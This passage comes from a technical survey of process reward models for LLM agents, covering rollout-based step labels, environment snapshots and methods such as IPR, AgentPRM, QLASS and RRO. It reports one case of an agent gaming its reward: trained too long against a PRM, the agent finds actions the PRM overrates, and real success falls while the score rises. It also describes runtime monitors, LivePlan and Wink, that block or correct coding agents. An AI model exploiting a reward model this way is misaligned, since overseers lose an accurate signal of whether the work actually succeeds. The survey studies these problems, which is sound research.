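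For example, suppose that the chance of success is 0.5 and that the next step will move it to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. Eight rollouts from the current point give an estimate with a variance of 0.25/8 = 0.031. Eight rollouts from the next point give an estimate with a variance of 0.21/8 + 0.04 = 0.066, where the 0.04 comes from not knowing which way the next step will go. Averaging the two estimates with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives a variance of 0.49 × 0.031 + 0.09 × 0.066 = 0.021, which would otherwise take about 12 rollouts from the current point. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues, the method made eight rollouts roughly as good as ten.

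In practice nobody knows the true chances, so ComMCS estimates the best weights from the PRM's predictions and leaves the label unchanged if no mixture seems to help. Sun and colleagues trained PRMs on 180,000 solutions with eight rollouts per step. With one base model, the PRM's choice among 32 solutions to each MATH problem was right 25.8% of the time with ComMCS and 23.6% without it. With a second base model, it was right 29.0% of the time in both cases.

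The improvement is worth having because it requires no extra rollouts. But it helps only as much as two extra rollouts would, and a close comparison needs nearly two hundred.

### Searching for the first error

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, a method that needs rollouts at fewer points. It starts from a solution with a wrong final answer and looks for the first mistake by binary search.

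The search begins with several rollouts from the middle of the solution. If at least one reaches the right answer, the first half counts as correct and the search moves to the second half. If none does, the mistake is probably in the first half. The search repeats this on the remaining half until one step is left. Luo and colleagues divide solutions into about 16 pieces and use eight rollouts at each point, so the search needs four tests and 32 rollouts, compared with 128 rollouts to test every piece.

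OmegaPRM also keeps all its rollouts in a tree and searches the failed ones in turn. It prioritizes failures that began from a point where most rollouts succeed, since these contain mistakes the model should have avoided. With the same amount of compute, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from running rollouts at every step. Binary search alone reduces the computation about fourfold here, so most of this 75-fold difference presumably comes from reusing rollouts.

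The PRM trained on these labels was only slightly better than the alternatives. Luo and colleagues report that Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH rose from 51% to 69.4%, but an unweighted majority vote over 64 solutions reached 67.2%. Weighting the votes with the new PRM added 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 for a PRM trained on PRM800K.

Later researchers have further reduced the computation needed to label steps. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) starts the search at a point that depends on the question's difficulty. In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych replace rollouts with a language model that compares each step with a reference solution, which took 2.3 times fewer tokens than a tree search.

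Binary search relies on a clean break, with success possible at every point before the mistake and at no point after it. An agent that can recover from mistakes breaks this pattern. Suppose that a customer-service agent takes eight steps:

| Step | What the agent does | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greets the customer | 0.6 |
| 2 | Asks for the order number | 0.6 |
| 3 | Opens the wrong customer's account | 0.1 |
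| 4 | Reads the list of orders | 0.1 |
| 5 | Notices the mix-up and opens the right account | 0.6 |
| 6 | Reads the right list | 0.6 |
| 7 | Cancels the wrong order for good | 0 |
| 8 | Tells the customer that the order is cancelled | 0 |

The search first runs eight rollouts from the point after step 4. At least one succeeds 57% of the time, and the search then moves to the second half and ends at step 7, so the mistake at step 3 is labeled correct. When all eight fail, the search moves to the first half and marks either step 3 or the harmless step 4 as the mistake. Overall, it marks step 4 about a quarter of the time and step 3 slightly less than a fifth of the time.

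More rollouts would make the result more consistent but wouldn't reveal the first error. With enough of them, the search would always end at step 7, the point after which the agent can't succeed. Knowing that point is useful, but step 3 would still receive no penalty, and the repair at step 5 would receive no credit. Measuring those changes requires an estimate before and after each step, so the search would no longer reduce the number of rollouts needed.

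### Putting the environment back

The cost formula counts actions but leaves out the work of returning to an earlier state. *DeltaBox* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that going back takes almost no work in text tasks, because the program only has to shorten the conversation. *AgentPro* (Deng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used tree search to label agents' steps and reports a 6.32% gain in accuracy on one such task, HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence.

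A coding agent deletes files, installs packages and edits code, and shortening the transcript doesn't undo these changes. Some agent systems use the version-control tool Git to restore a project's files, but a program that is still running keeps its old data in memory and may rely on the contents of files that no longer exist. Recovering the true state then requires repeating every earlier action.

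Dong and colleagues measured how long it takes to save and restore the complete state, including files and memory, while an agent searched for repairs to SWE-bench tasks. E2B and CubeSandbox are existing systems that run each agent in a virtual machine and save a copy of that machine. DeltaBox, which Dong and colleagues built, records only what has changed since the last save. On average, a step changed 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the files. The last column gives the estimated total time, based on these measurements, for 50 saves and 1,250 restores, which is enough to label a 50-step trajectory with K = m = 5.

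| Method | Save | Restore | 50 saves and 1,250 restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying files and repeating actions | 0.1–10 s | 14.2 s | about 5 hours |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s | 14 minutes |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | 10 minutes |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | 3 seconds |

Copying the files took 4% of the 14.2 seconds. Restarting the agent and reloading its data took 45%, and repeating its earlier actions took 51%. DeltaBox can also start up to 64 copies from one saved state, at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds per copy, which suits a method that needs many rollouts from the same point.

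In Dong and colleagues' tests, saving and restoring took 39% to 51% of the total time with the older systems and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. Their agents used tree search, which saves after nearly every action and often restores earlier states, whereas rollout labelling restores a state once and then lets the agent run to the end. If the model needs only two seconds per action, running the 31,875 actions in sequence takes about 18 hours, while E2B's saves and restores take 10 minutes. Fast snapshots therefore eliminate the extra time spent on replay but barely reduce the time spent running the agent, which makes up most of the total.

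Web environments have been harder to reset. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) describes training on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. The researchers restarted the servers by hand after each pass through all the tasks. Rollout labels would have required resetting the sites to the middle of a task for every rollout.

Newer systems make it easier to run many copies of an environment. In *WEBSERV*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let copies of a website share all unchanged data. The copies started about five times faster and used about 240 times less storage, so one machine could run more than 200 at once. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) reports training computer-use agents with 128 environments per update, from eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. Labelling a single 50-step trajectory with K = m = 5 would take 1,250 rollouts, nearly ten times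 as many as one of those updates.

A snapshot also covers only the machine it came from. Oh and colleagues give sent emails and deleted files as examples of actions an agent can't take back. A snapshot can restore a file deleted inside the sandbox, but it can't recall an email sent to a real recipient. Developers can avoid the problem by giving the agent a simulated mail server, but the labels then describe the simulation, and developers have to build a simulation for every service the agent uses.

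Live services also change between rollouts. Zhang lists web pages that are updated or differ between visitors, requests that fail or hit a usage limit, programs whose output varies from run to run, and users who answer differently each time. Some of this variation is random, and more rollouts will average it out. More rollouts won't correct for a lasting change to a web page, because every rollout after the change measures the step's value on the new page.

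### Saved states and text records

Zhang sets out when a comparison between two actions measures their real effect. The effect of action a relative to an alternative a′ is

effect = average of [R(a) − R(a′)], with both actions taken from the same state,

where R(a) is the outcome reward after the agent takes a and the task runs to its end.

According to Zhang's first proposition, developers can estimate this effect without bias if they restore the same state before each action. The state must include everything that influences what happens next, such as the contents of a database, whether or not the agent can see it. Both branches must also use the same step limit, scoring rule, treatment of chance and policy for later actions.

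The effect of an action depends on the alternative, a′, it is compared with. If a′ comes from the policy's choices at that point, the effect is the advantage defined earlier. If a′ is a fixed default, such as doing nothing, the effect is a different quantity, and the same action may look good by one measure and bad by the other.

Zhang's second proposition is that a text record of what the agent read, what it did and the rewards it received may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt, without restored states or further assumptions. Zhang proves this with a coin flip that doesn't appear in the record.

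Suppose a website shows each visitor one of two versions of a page, chosen by a coin flip. The agent sees the version in a screenshot and clicks "Confirm" on one and "Skip" on the other, and the task always succeeds. The text record leaves out the screenshot, so the history before the click looks the same every time. Half the records contain "Confirm", half contain "Skip", and all have a reward of 1.

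The table describes two possible situations that would both produce these records. They differ only in what would have happened if the agent had clicked the other button.

| Coin | Agent clicks | Reward | Reward for the other button, world 1 | Reward for the other button, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Confirm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | Skip | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, "Confirm" always works, while "Skip" works only after tails. The average reward is 1 for "Confirm" and ½ for "Skip", so the effect of "Confirm" is +½. In world 2, "Skip" always works and "Confirm" works only after heads, so the effect is −½. No number of records would let us distinguish the two worlds, whereas noise in rollouts shrinks with more rollouts.

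The developers can answer the question with a single restart. They restore the page that the agent saw after heads and click "Skip", which gives a reward of 0 in world 1 and 1 in world 2. Feeding the text record back to the model would not be enough, because the record doesn't contain the version of the page. Zhang therefore asks researchers to state whether they re-entered the text, resumed the model's exact internal state or restored the environment. He also recommends running identical branches several times to see how much the results differ when nothing has changed.

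The counterexample requires the agent's choice to depend on something that the record left out. If the record contains everything the model received as input, the model's choice between two actions is random given that input, much like the assignment of patients in a clinical trial. Comparing enough attempts with exactly the same history would then reveal the average effect of that choice, even if the environment had hidden state. But long trajectories rarely have exactly the same history, so most records contain only one action from each point and nothing to compare it with.

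## How step rewards guide an agent

Developers can use step rewards to select preference pairs for DPO, to guide reinforcement learning or to choose an agent's actions while it works. Most experiments on these methods used small models that are now old, so the scores are evidence about the methods but provide little evidence about today's agents.

### Preference pairs from expert trajectories

In iterative step-level process refinement (IPR), Xiong and colleagues look for points where an agent does worse than an expert and train it on the difference. They first use supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-2-7B to reproduce expert trajectories, some by people and some by GPT-4. A frozen copy of this first agent, called the scorer, runs all the rollouts.

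Each round of IPR has four stages:

1. The agent receives the opening steps of an expert trajectory and continues to the end of the task on its own. It does this from every step of the trajectory.
2. The scorer runs five rollouts after the expert's next action and five after the agent's. The average outcome reward is the action's step reward.
3. If the agent's action scores lower by more than a set margin, and its own attempt also ended with a lower reward than the expert's, the two continuations become a preference pair.
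4. The agent trains on the pairs, and the updated agent starts the next round.

Suppose the expert chose blue shoes and the agent chose black. The rollouts might average 0.95 after blue and 0.75 after black. The gap of 0.2 is well above WebShop's margin of 0.01, so IPR keeps the pair.

The pair contains everything from that step to the end of each attempt. IPR therefore no longer penalises the steps before the mistake, but it still penalises every step after it.

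The training loss has three parts:

loss = DPO loss on whole trajectories + DPO loss on the continuations + imitation loss on successful trajectories.

The main baseline is exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), which applies DPO to whole trajectories and uses no step rewards. Step-PPO uses the step rewards in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives average outcome rewards, multiplied by 100.

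| Training method | WebShop | InterCode-SQL | ALFWorld, familiar settings | ALFWorld, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| Step-PPO | 64.0 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 |

IPR's gains over ETO on ALFWorld amount to two or three tasks out of about 140 and could be due to chance. The results on WebShop and InterCode-SQL are more convincing because IPR also beat ETO by 2.3 to 5.8 points on both tasks with three other models, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B.

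Removing the step-level DPO loss lowered the WebShop score from 71.3 to 66.4, while removing the whole-trajectory loss lowered it only to 70.2. Removing the imitation loss had the largest effect, reducing the score to 61.8 on WebShop and 31.7 on InterCode-SQL. This supports the earlier concern that DPO alone can make good actions less likely.

Xiong and colleagues also checked the pairs against a rule that scores each WebShop page by how closely it matches the requested product. Up to 82% of the pairs were consistent with the rule. But the two actions in each pair had to differ by at least 0.35 in this check, compared with 0.01 in training. Five rollouts are too few to measure small gaps reliably, so the training pairs were probably less accurate, although the condition on the final reward would have removed some mistakes.

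Labelling a five-step WebShop trajectory takes about 150 actions by the earlier cost formula, assuming two actions per step and five rollouts per action. Three rounds of IPR took 5.3 hours on eight A100 GPUs, compared with 2.5 hours for ETO, and brought IPR's WebShop score to 68.2, less than a point above ETO's. IPR reached the 71.3 shown in the table after a fourth round, and a fifth lowered its score to 68.1.

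IPR doesn't need a PRM, but Xiong and colleagues trained one on 70,000 actions with rollout labels to test whether it could replace the scorer. On WebShop, Llama-3-8B scored 70.6 with pairs chosen by the PRM, compared with 66.2 for ETO and 72.0 with fresh rollouts. None of the PRM's training data came from Llama-3-8B, so developers may be able to collect labels once and reuse them. For Llama-2-7B, the PRM gave less than half the gain that rollouts did.

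### Reinforcement learning with a PRM

IPR's scorer never changes, so its labels describe the original agent even after training has improved the current one. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) retrains the PRM as the agent improves. He calls the method AgentPRM, a name that Xi and colleagues later gave to a different method. Each round of training has three stages.

The agent tries each task several times. A program groups the attempts that share the same history and next action, and averages their outcome rewards. If four attempts opened the fridge at the same point and three succeeded at the task, that action gets a label of about 0.75. Every attempt runs from start to finish, so developers never need to restore an environment to the middle of a task.

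**Training the PRM.** The PRM learns to predict these averages. If q is the label and Q is the prediction, the loss is

loss = −[q log Q + (1 − q) log(1 − Q)],

which is lowest when Q equals q.

**Updating the policy.** The policy proposes alternative actions for histories from the collected attempts. The PRM ranks the proposals, and DPO makes the better one more likely. The agent doesn't carry out these actions, so this stage needs no contact with the environment. The aim is to maximise

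average PRM score − β × distance from the previous round's policy.

The second term keeps the policy close to the one whose attempts trained the PRM, because the PRM's scores become less reliable as the policy's behaviour changes.

Choudhury used Llama-3.2-3B for both the policy and the PRM. The table shows the share of tasks solved in ALFWorld's new settings, with a limit of 30 actions. In the last column, the agent generates 16 candidates at each step and takes the one the PRM scores highest.

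| Policy | Acting alone | PRM chooses among 16 actions |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

GPT-4o solved 65.7% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 76.1%, both using only prompts. Choudhury did not test the same 3B model trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes alone, which would have been a more useful baseline. The experiment therefore shows that the method works, but not how much the step rewards contributed.

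It is also unclear how many attempts the labels require. Choudhury reports 10,000 attempts per round when describing the main experiment, but 70,000 when comparing it with another method. At about 15 actions per attempt, 10,000 attempts take 150,000 actions. With five candidates and five rollouts each, the same number of actions would label only 50 trajectories of 15 steps. Grouping attempts takes far fewer actions per label, but few histories occur more than once, so many labels are based on a single attempt.

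Too much training against the PRM made the agent worse. With a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, going from 82% to 70%, while the PRM's average score kept rising. The agent was finding actions that the PRM overrated. Choudhury trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree when this happened, but their scores all rose together. The only reliable warning was the success rate in the environment, which is slow to measure. Retraining the PRM on attempts by the latest version of the agent let the agent improve further.

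Changing how the policy was updated helped even with the same PRM. In the first round, Choudhury took half of the histories from an expert's attempts, and the peak success rate rose from 73.9% to 82%. Prompting the agent to try different strategies raised it to 84%. The standard method therefore left some of the PRM's information unused, because the agent rarely reached good situations or proposed varied actions.

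Noise in the labels could also destabilise training. In another run with 10,000 attempts, success fell from about 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then trained the PRM on a mixture,

0.5 × Q_π(s, a) + 0.5 × A_μ(s, a),

where μ is a reference policy that solved 65% of the tasks. This is similar to Setlur and colleagues' use of a prover. Training became steady and success reached 82%, well above the reference policy's own level. However, estimating the reference policy's advantages took 70,000 attempts, so the more stable training was not free.

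### Step rewards from demonstrations

AgentPRM needs an outcome reward for every attempt. InversePRM, which Choudhury introduced in the same paper, learns from expert demonstrations instead. It assumes that the expert's steps earn more reward than the agent's and fits a scoring rule to that assumption.

A PRM score estimates all the reward still to come. Subtracting the next step's score therefore gives the reward for the current step alone:

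r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the situation after the step, a′ is the current policy's next action, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. InversePRM trains the PRM so that r is high for the expert's steps and low for the agent's. If the expert and the agent take an action equally often in the same situation, its effects on training roughly cancel. The policy then trains against the PRM as before, and its new attempts join the examples of the agent's behaviour.

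Choudhury used 10,000 demonstrations from an 8B agent that solved 91.0% of the ALFWorld tasks. The same 3B model as before solved 82.8% after one round of InversePRM and 86.6% after two, compared with 63.4% when it was trained to imitate the demonstrations. Choudhury attributes the difference to recovery from mistakes. Imitation trains the model only on situations the 8B agent reached, whereas InversePRM also trains it on situations it reaches itself.

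AgentPRM reached 73.9% after one round, using 70,000 attempts. InversePRM's advantage over it partly reflects the quality of the demonstrations. Training the expert that produced them required feedback from GPT-4o, which the number of attempts doesn't include. InversePRM is most useful when good demonstrations already exist and success is hard to check automatically.

### Choosing each action at run time

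A PRM can also compare possible actions before the agent takes one, as in the last column of Choudhury's table. *QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) builds a PRM for this purpose from a tree of attempts at each training task.

The root of the tree is the task, and each branch is one attempt. An agent based on Llama-2-7B-Chat and trained by imitation starts new branches from the early steps of earlier attempts. In WebShop it branches only within the first three steps, and in ALFWorld within the first eight. It stops adding branches to an attempt that ended with zero reward, which saves computation but leaves fewer recoveries from bad starts in the tree.

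The final rewards then pass back up the tree:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × the highest Q among the next actions tried.

The immediate reward r is usually zero until the end, and γ is 0.9. Suppose that the tree contains three attempts that open the same item and end two steps later, with rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0. Their average is 0.58. QLASS instead uses the best one and gives the opening of the item a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. (It then rescales the values in each tree to lie between 0 and 1.)

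Scoring a step by the best result that follows it measures how well the task can go if the agent chooses well later on, which suits an agent that will have the PRM's help at every step. But one lucky result can give a poor action a high value, particularly where the environment's responses vary. When Lin and colleagues used different step values to select training data, the best result worked better than the average.

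At run time, the agent proposes two actions at each step and takes the one with the higher predicted value. The table compares QLASS with ETO and with best-of-six, which makes six full attempts and keeps the one with the highest true outcome reward. SciWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments. In each pair of scores, the first is for familiar settings and the second is for new ones.

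| Method | WebShop | SciWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.1 | 67.4 / 53.0 | 60.0 / 67.2 |
| Best-of-six | 67.9 | 70.2 / 57.6 | 62.1 / 69.4 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 / 65.0 | 68.6 / 72.4 |
| QLASS | 70.3 | 75.3 / 66.4 | 77.9 / 82.8 |

QLASS and best-of-six had the same search budget. QLASS's advantage was largest in ALFWorld, where expert trajectories average 10 turns, compared with about 5 in WebShop. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the imitation-trained agent cools a lettuce, puts it on the counter and then keeps opening and closing the fridge until it runs out of steps. The PRM assigns a value of 0.10 to closing the fridge too early and a much higher value to cooling the lettuce.

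The PRM can help only if the candidates differ. In WebShop, the candidates were often too similar, so Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword the instruction to produce more variety. They also did this for best-of-six.

QLASS needs no human step labels, but building the trees takes time. On four or eight A6000 GPUs, the whole process, including training and the final tests, took one or two days for WebShop and four or five for ALFWorld or SciWorld. Every later task also requires a second candidate action and two PRM scores per step.

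The published algorithm can make several guided attempts and keep the one with the highest true final reward. Any score obtained this way partly reflects choosing the best attempt afterward. An agent shopping for a real customer can't buy several pairs of shoes and keep only the best.

### Ranking whole attempts or steering each step

Best-of-six ranks finished attempts, while QLASS guides the agent's actions during an attempt. Ranking uses more information because the consequences of every action are visible by the end of an attempt. Guiding the agent requires the PRM to predict those consequences, but the agent carries out only one sequence of actions instead of six.

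Step scores can also be used to rank attempts, which is how Deng and colleagues choose training data in AgentPro. From each step of an attempt, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct makes three rollouts, and the step counts as good if any of them succeeds. A PRM trained on these labels then scores four new attempts at each task. The agent trains on the attempt with the highest average step score, and repeats the process for five rounds. The agent does not use the PRM at test time.

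AgentPro solved 40.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 34.1% for the best baseline, and 52.7% of WebShop tasks, compared with 40.7%. The baselines used the same model with different prompts and no further training, so the gains reflect both the process reward model and fine-tuning. On 100 HotpotQA questions, accuracy was 32% with one rollout per step, 39% with three and 42% with nine, so most of the improvement came from the first few rollouts.

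An average step score can hide a disastrous step. AgentPro averages the PRM's confidence across steps, counting it as positive for a good step and negative for a bad one. If the PRM judges nine steps of a ten-step attempt good and one bad, each with 90% confidence, the attempt scores (9 × 0.9 − 0.9)/10 = 0.72. An attempt with ten steps judged good at 60% confidence scores 0.6, so the attempt with the mistake ranks higher, even if the mistake was as serious as canceling the wrong order.

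The main reason to prefer steering over ranking finished attempts is that some actions can't be undone. Suppose a customer-service agent picks the right order to cancel 70% of the time. If it makes six attempts on the live system, the chance that at least one cancels the wrong order is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%, and ranking the attempts afterwards doesn't restore that order. Ranking is safe only if the attempts run in a copy of the system, and the agent must then repeat the best one on the real system, where the replies may differ.

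With steering, the agent can propose two actions and carry out only one. If the proposals are independent, both are right 49% of the time, both are wrong 9% of the time, and exactly one is right 42% of the time. A PRM that picks the right one in 80% of those cases raises the chance of cancelling the right order to 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.8 ≈ 83%. The risk of an irreversible mistake falls from 30% to 17%. Even a perfect PRM can't help when both proposals are wrong, unless the agent can decline both and ask the customer.

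Oh and colleagues consider rollout labels infeasible at scale for agents, partly because some actions are irreversible. The steps where steering matters most may therefore have the fewest reliable labels.

In mathematics, a program can search several steps ahead by extending many partial solutions and dropping the worst. Choudhury considers this impractical for agents because they can't list the environment's possible replies in advance. Steering avoids this problem because the agent compares only possible next actions, then waits for the environment's reply before choosing again.

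### Steering and correcting software agents

Software agents usually work on a copy of the code, so developers can run several attempts and rank them. Steering can still save time because running tests and commands is slow. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, estimate the cost of each approach for tasks of about T steps:

ranking N attempts: N · T · (cost of a proposal + cost of running an action) + N · cost of scoring an attempt

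steering with K proposals: T · (K · cost of a proposal + K · cost of a PRM score + cost of running one action).

Suppose a proposal takes 2 seconds, a PRM score takes 1 second and running an action takes 15 seconds, with nothing run in parallel. Six attempts of 70 steps would take about 119 minutes, before any scoring. Steering one 70-step attempt with six proposals per step would take about 39 minutes. If actions ran instantly, steering would be slower, at 21 minutes compared with 14, because both methods need 420 proposals but steering also has to score them.

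Han and colleagues tested steering on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked software issues. For each proposed action, the PRM scores the attempt so far plus that action. The table shows results for their agent based on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Method | Issues solved | Minutes per issue | Actions run per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unguided attempt | 63.5% | 22.4 | 70 |
| Ranking parallel attempts | 69.9% | 63.8 | 392 |
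| Steering | 71.2% | 36.5 | 128 |

Steering solved only six or seven more issues than ranking, a difference that could be due to chance, but it ran about a third as many actions. With a 4B model, steering raised the success rate only slightly, from 38.9% for a single attempt to 40.7%. Han and colleagues suggest that the PRM can help more when the agent is stronger.

Their PRM needed no step labels. It learned from pairs of complete attempts in which one passed the tests and the other failed, or in which another language model, MiniMax 2.5, judged one to be better under a rubric for that issue. This avoids rollouts from every step, but developers still pay for full attempts and MiniMax's judgements. The PRM also has to score unfinished attempts at run time, although it learned from finished ones. The results suggest that it does this well enough to be useful, but they don't show how often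 its individual choices were right.

Other systems intervene only when something seems to be going wrong. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, which checks each proposed action against fixed rules before it runs. LivePlan blocks some actions, such as submitting a fix without testing it or repeating the same loop. For less serious problems, such as a long search through the code, it lets the action run and adds either a standard message or advice from a stronger language model.

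The monitor is not a PRM and needs no training labels, but its results are relevant because Liu and colleagues compared it with having the same advisor review the attempt every five steps. The table shows the share of Python issues solved in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks.

| Agent's model | No advice | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
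| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

Much of the improvement over no advice may come from the stronger model's help. But the last two columns used the same advisor, so the difference of 2.3 to 5.3 points between them reflects when and how the system intervened. In one failed attempt, the regular advisor told the agent to keep searching just after the agent had found the bug. By the time the advisor suggested a fix, the agent had decided to stop. Across both benchmarks, LivePlan added about $0.08 to the average cost of an issue, and standard messages without the advisor gave smaller gains.

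Meta has tested a similar approach with its own engineers. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) found misbehaviour in about 29% of some 43,000 coding-agent trajectories, mostly ignored instructions and failed tool calls. Wink uses a language model to review the trajectory at regular intervals and adds a correction when it detects a problem. It needs no step labels beyond the examples Nanda and colleagues used to write and check its prompts.

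Another language model read the 15 steps after the intervention in 5,194 trajectories that had one intervention, and classified 91% as recovered. This figure probably overstates the effect. Some agents would have recovered without help, and those that didn't recover were more likely to receive a second intervention, which removed them from the group. Recovery also means only that the problem stopped and the agent made progress, so the task may still have failed. A 15-day trial that randomly split live traffic is better evidence. It found statistically significant reductions in tool-call failures, tokens per session and the number of times engineers had to step in.

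Wink reviews the trajectory in the background so that the agent never waits. A correction can therefore arrive after the agent has acted on its mistake. This is acceptable when the agent is rereading a file. Preventing an irreversible action, however, requires a check before the action runs, as in LivePlan and SWE-TRACE.

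## Using rollouts only where they matter

In the shoe example, only the choices of colour and size changed the agent's chance of success. Rollouts from the other three steps would have used about as much compute and shown no change. Developers can save compute by trying fewer actions at each step, or by running rollouts only at the steps that seem decisive.

### Stopping the search early

Wang, Yang and colleagues tried fewer actions in Reward Rising Optimization (RRO), the 2025 method mentioned earlier for its use of DPO. RRO samples possible next actions one at a time:

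1. The agent proposes an action, and rollouts give its average outcome reward.
2. If this reward is at least as high as the previous step's, the search stops. Otherwise the agent proposes another action.
3. The actions with the highest and lowest rewards become a preference pair for DPO.

The aim is to collect trajectories whose rewards rise or hold steady from step to step. The experiments used Gemma-2 2B, which is small and now old. For each method, the table gives the average outcome reward, multiplied by 100, and the number of samples that Wang, Yang and colleagues list.

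| Method | WebShop | Samples | InterCode-SQL | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 48.94 | 0 | 45.33 | 0 |
| ETO | 52.34 | 1 | 47.13 | 1 |
| IPR | 61.39 | 4 | 52.39 | 3 |
| Five candidates at every step | 61.20 | 5 | 54.68 | 5 |
| RRO | 62.91 | 1.86 | 55.08 | 1.64 |

The comparison with five fixed candidates is the most informative, because the two methods differ mainly in when they stop sampling candidates. RRO leads by only 1.7 points on WebShop and 0.4 on InterCode-SQL, but it used about a third as many candidates per step.

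The figures for IPR, 4 and 3, probably refer to training rounds instead, because Xiong and colleagues try only one new action per step in each round.

The sample counts also exclude the rollouts for each candidate. With five rollouts per candidate, RRO would need about nine rollouts per WebShop step. At that rate, labelling a 50-step trajectory from saved states would take about 11,900 actions, compared with 31,875 for five candidates per step. This is a useful reduction, but the number of actions still grows with the square of the trajectory's length. RRO also has to finish one candidate's rollouts before determining whether another candidate is needed, whereas fixed sampling can run all candidates' rollouts in parallel.

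### How many candidates the rule needs

RRO is mathematically justified because an acceptable next action always exists. The value before a step is an average over the policy's possible next actions, so at least one of them must be at least as good as that average.

This holds only if the previous step's reward equals the value of the agent's current situation. Suppose a website returns a helpful page with a value of 0.8 half the time and a useless page with a value of 0.2 otherwise. The action that loads the page then has a value of 0.5. If the useless page appears and the best action on it has a value of 0.3, no candidate will reach 0.5, however many the agent samples.

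Even when an acceptable action exists, the argument puts no limit on how long the search will take. If the policy proposes such an action 2% of the time, finding one takes 50 draws on average.

In the earlier search example, the value before the step is 0.5, and the policy takes action A (value 0.8) a quarter of the time and action B (value 0.4) otherwise. If RRO had these exact values instead of noisy rollout estimates, it would stop only at A, after four draws on average.

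Now suppose that RRO knows the 0.5 exactly but estimates each candidate's value from five rollouts. A candidate needs at least three successes to stop the search. A gets them 94% of the time and B gets them 32% of the time, so the chance that any one draw ends the search is

0.25 × 0.94 + 0.75 × 0.32 ≈ 0.47.

The expected number of draws falls to 1/0.47, or about 2.1. About half of the 0.47 comes from B, so about half of the searches end by accepting the worse action.

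| | Exact values | Five rollouts per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of candidates | 4 | 2.1 |
| Searches that end with the worse action | 0% | 50% |
| Steps where the first candidate ends the search | 25% | 47% |
| Steps that give a pair preferring A to B | 75% | 26% |

When the first candidate ends the search, RRO has only one action and can't form a pair unless it draws again. In nearly all the other steps in the right-hand column, both actions in the pair are B, so the pair provides no training signal. If the 0.5 is also an average of five rollouts, the search takes about 2.3 draws and ends with the worse action 55% of the time.

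A low candidate count can therefore be a sign of noise. In this example, five fixed candidates with five rollouts each would produce a correct pair in about 62% of steps, or about eight candidates per correct pair, the same as for RRO. Early stopping saves compute at each step but also produces fewer useful pairs.

The published averages suggest that many searches in the experiments stopped at the first candidate. If every candidate had the same chance of ending the search, the WebShop average of 1.86 candidates would mean that 54% of searches there stopped at the first. The remaining pairs were still enough to train an agent that scored well in this comparison.

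Wang, Yang and colleagues also measured how often the reward rose from one step to the next:

| Part of the trajectory | WebShop, before and after RRO | InterCode-SQL, before and after RRO |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 1.33%, 0.75% | 15.67%, 22.42% |
| Middle third | 32.75%, 33.95% | 41.75%, 43.83% |
| Final third | 9.00%, 10.36% | 40.87%, 45.29% |

RRO accepts ties as well as increases in reward, which may explain why it averaged so few draws per step. If it accepted only strict increases, a rate of 1.33% would mean about 75 draws per step early in a WebShop task. The average may also be low because a third of a typical WebShop trajectory is only one or two steps, and the first step has no earlier reward to compare with.

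The share of rising rewards is a poor measure of an agent's quality because progress averages to zero under any policy, as explained earlier. Even an agent that always takes the best action cannot improve on its own average.

### More candidates or more rollouts

RRO reduces the number of candidates, but most of the noise in the example comes from what happens after the candidate. For a chance of success of 0.5, the outcome has a variance of 0.25. The choice between A and B accounts for only 0.03 of this:

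0.25 × (0.8 − 0.5)² + 0.75 × (0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.03.

The other 0.22 comes from luck in the rollouts.

Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi (2026), in *EPIG-Tree*, use a similar split to decide how to spend compute. Trying another action reduces uncertainty about which action is best, while running more rollouts after the same action reduces uncertainty about its value. They prove that the number of rollouts for each action should be proportional to

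weight × sensitivity × σ / √cost.

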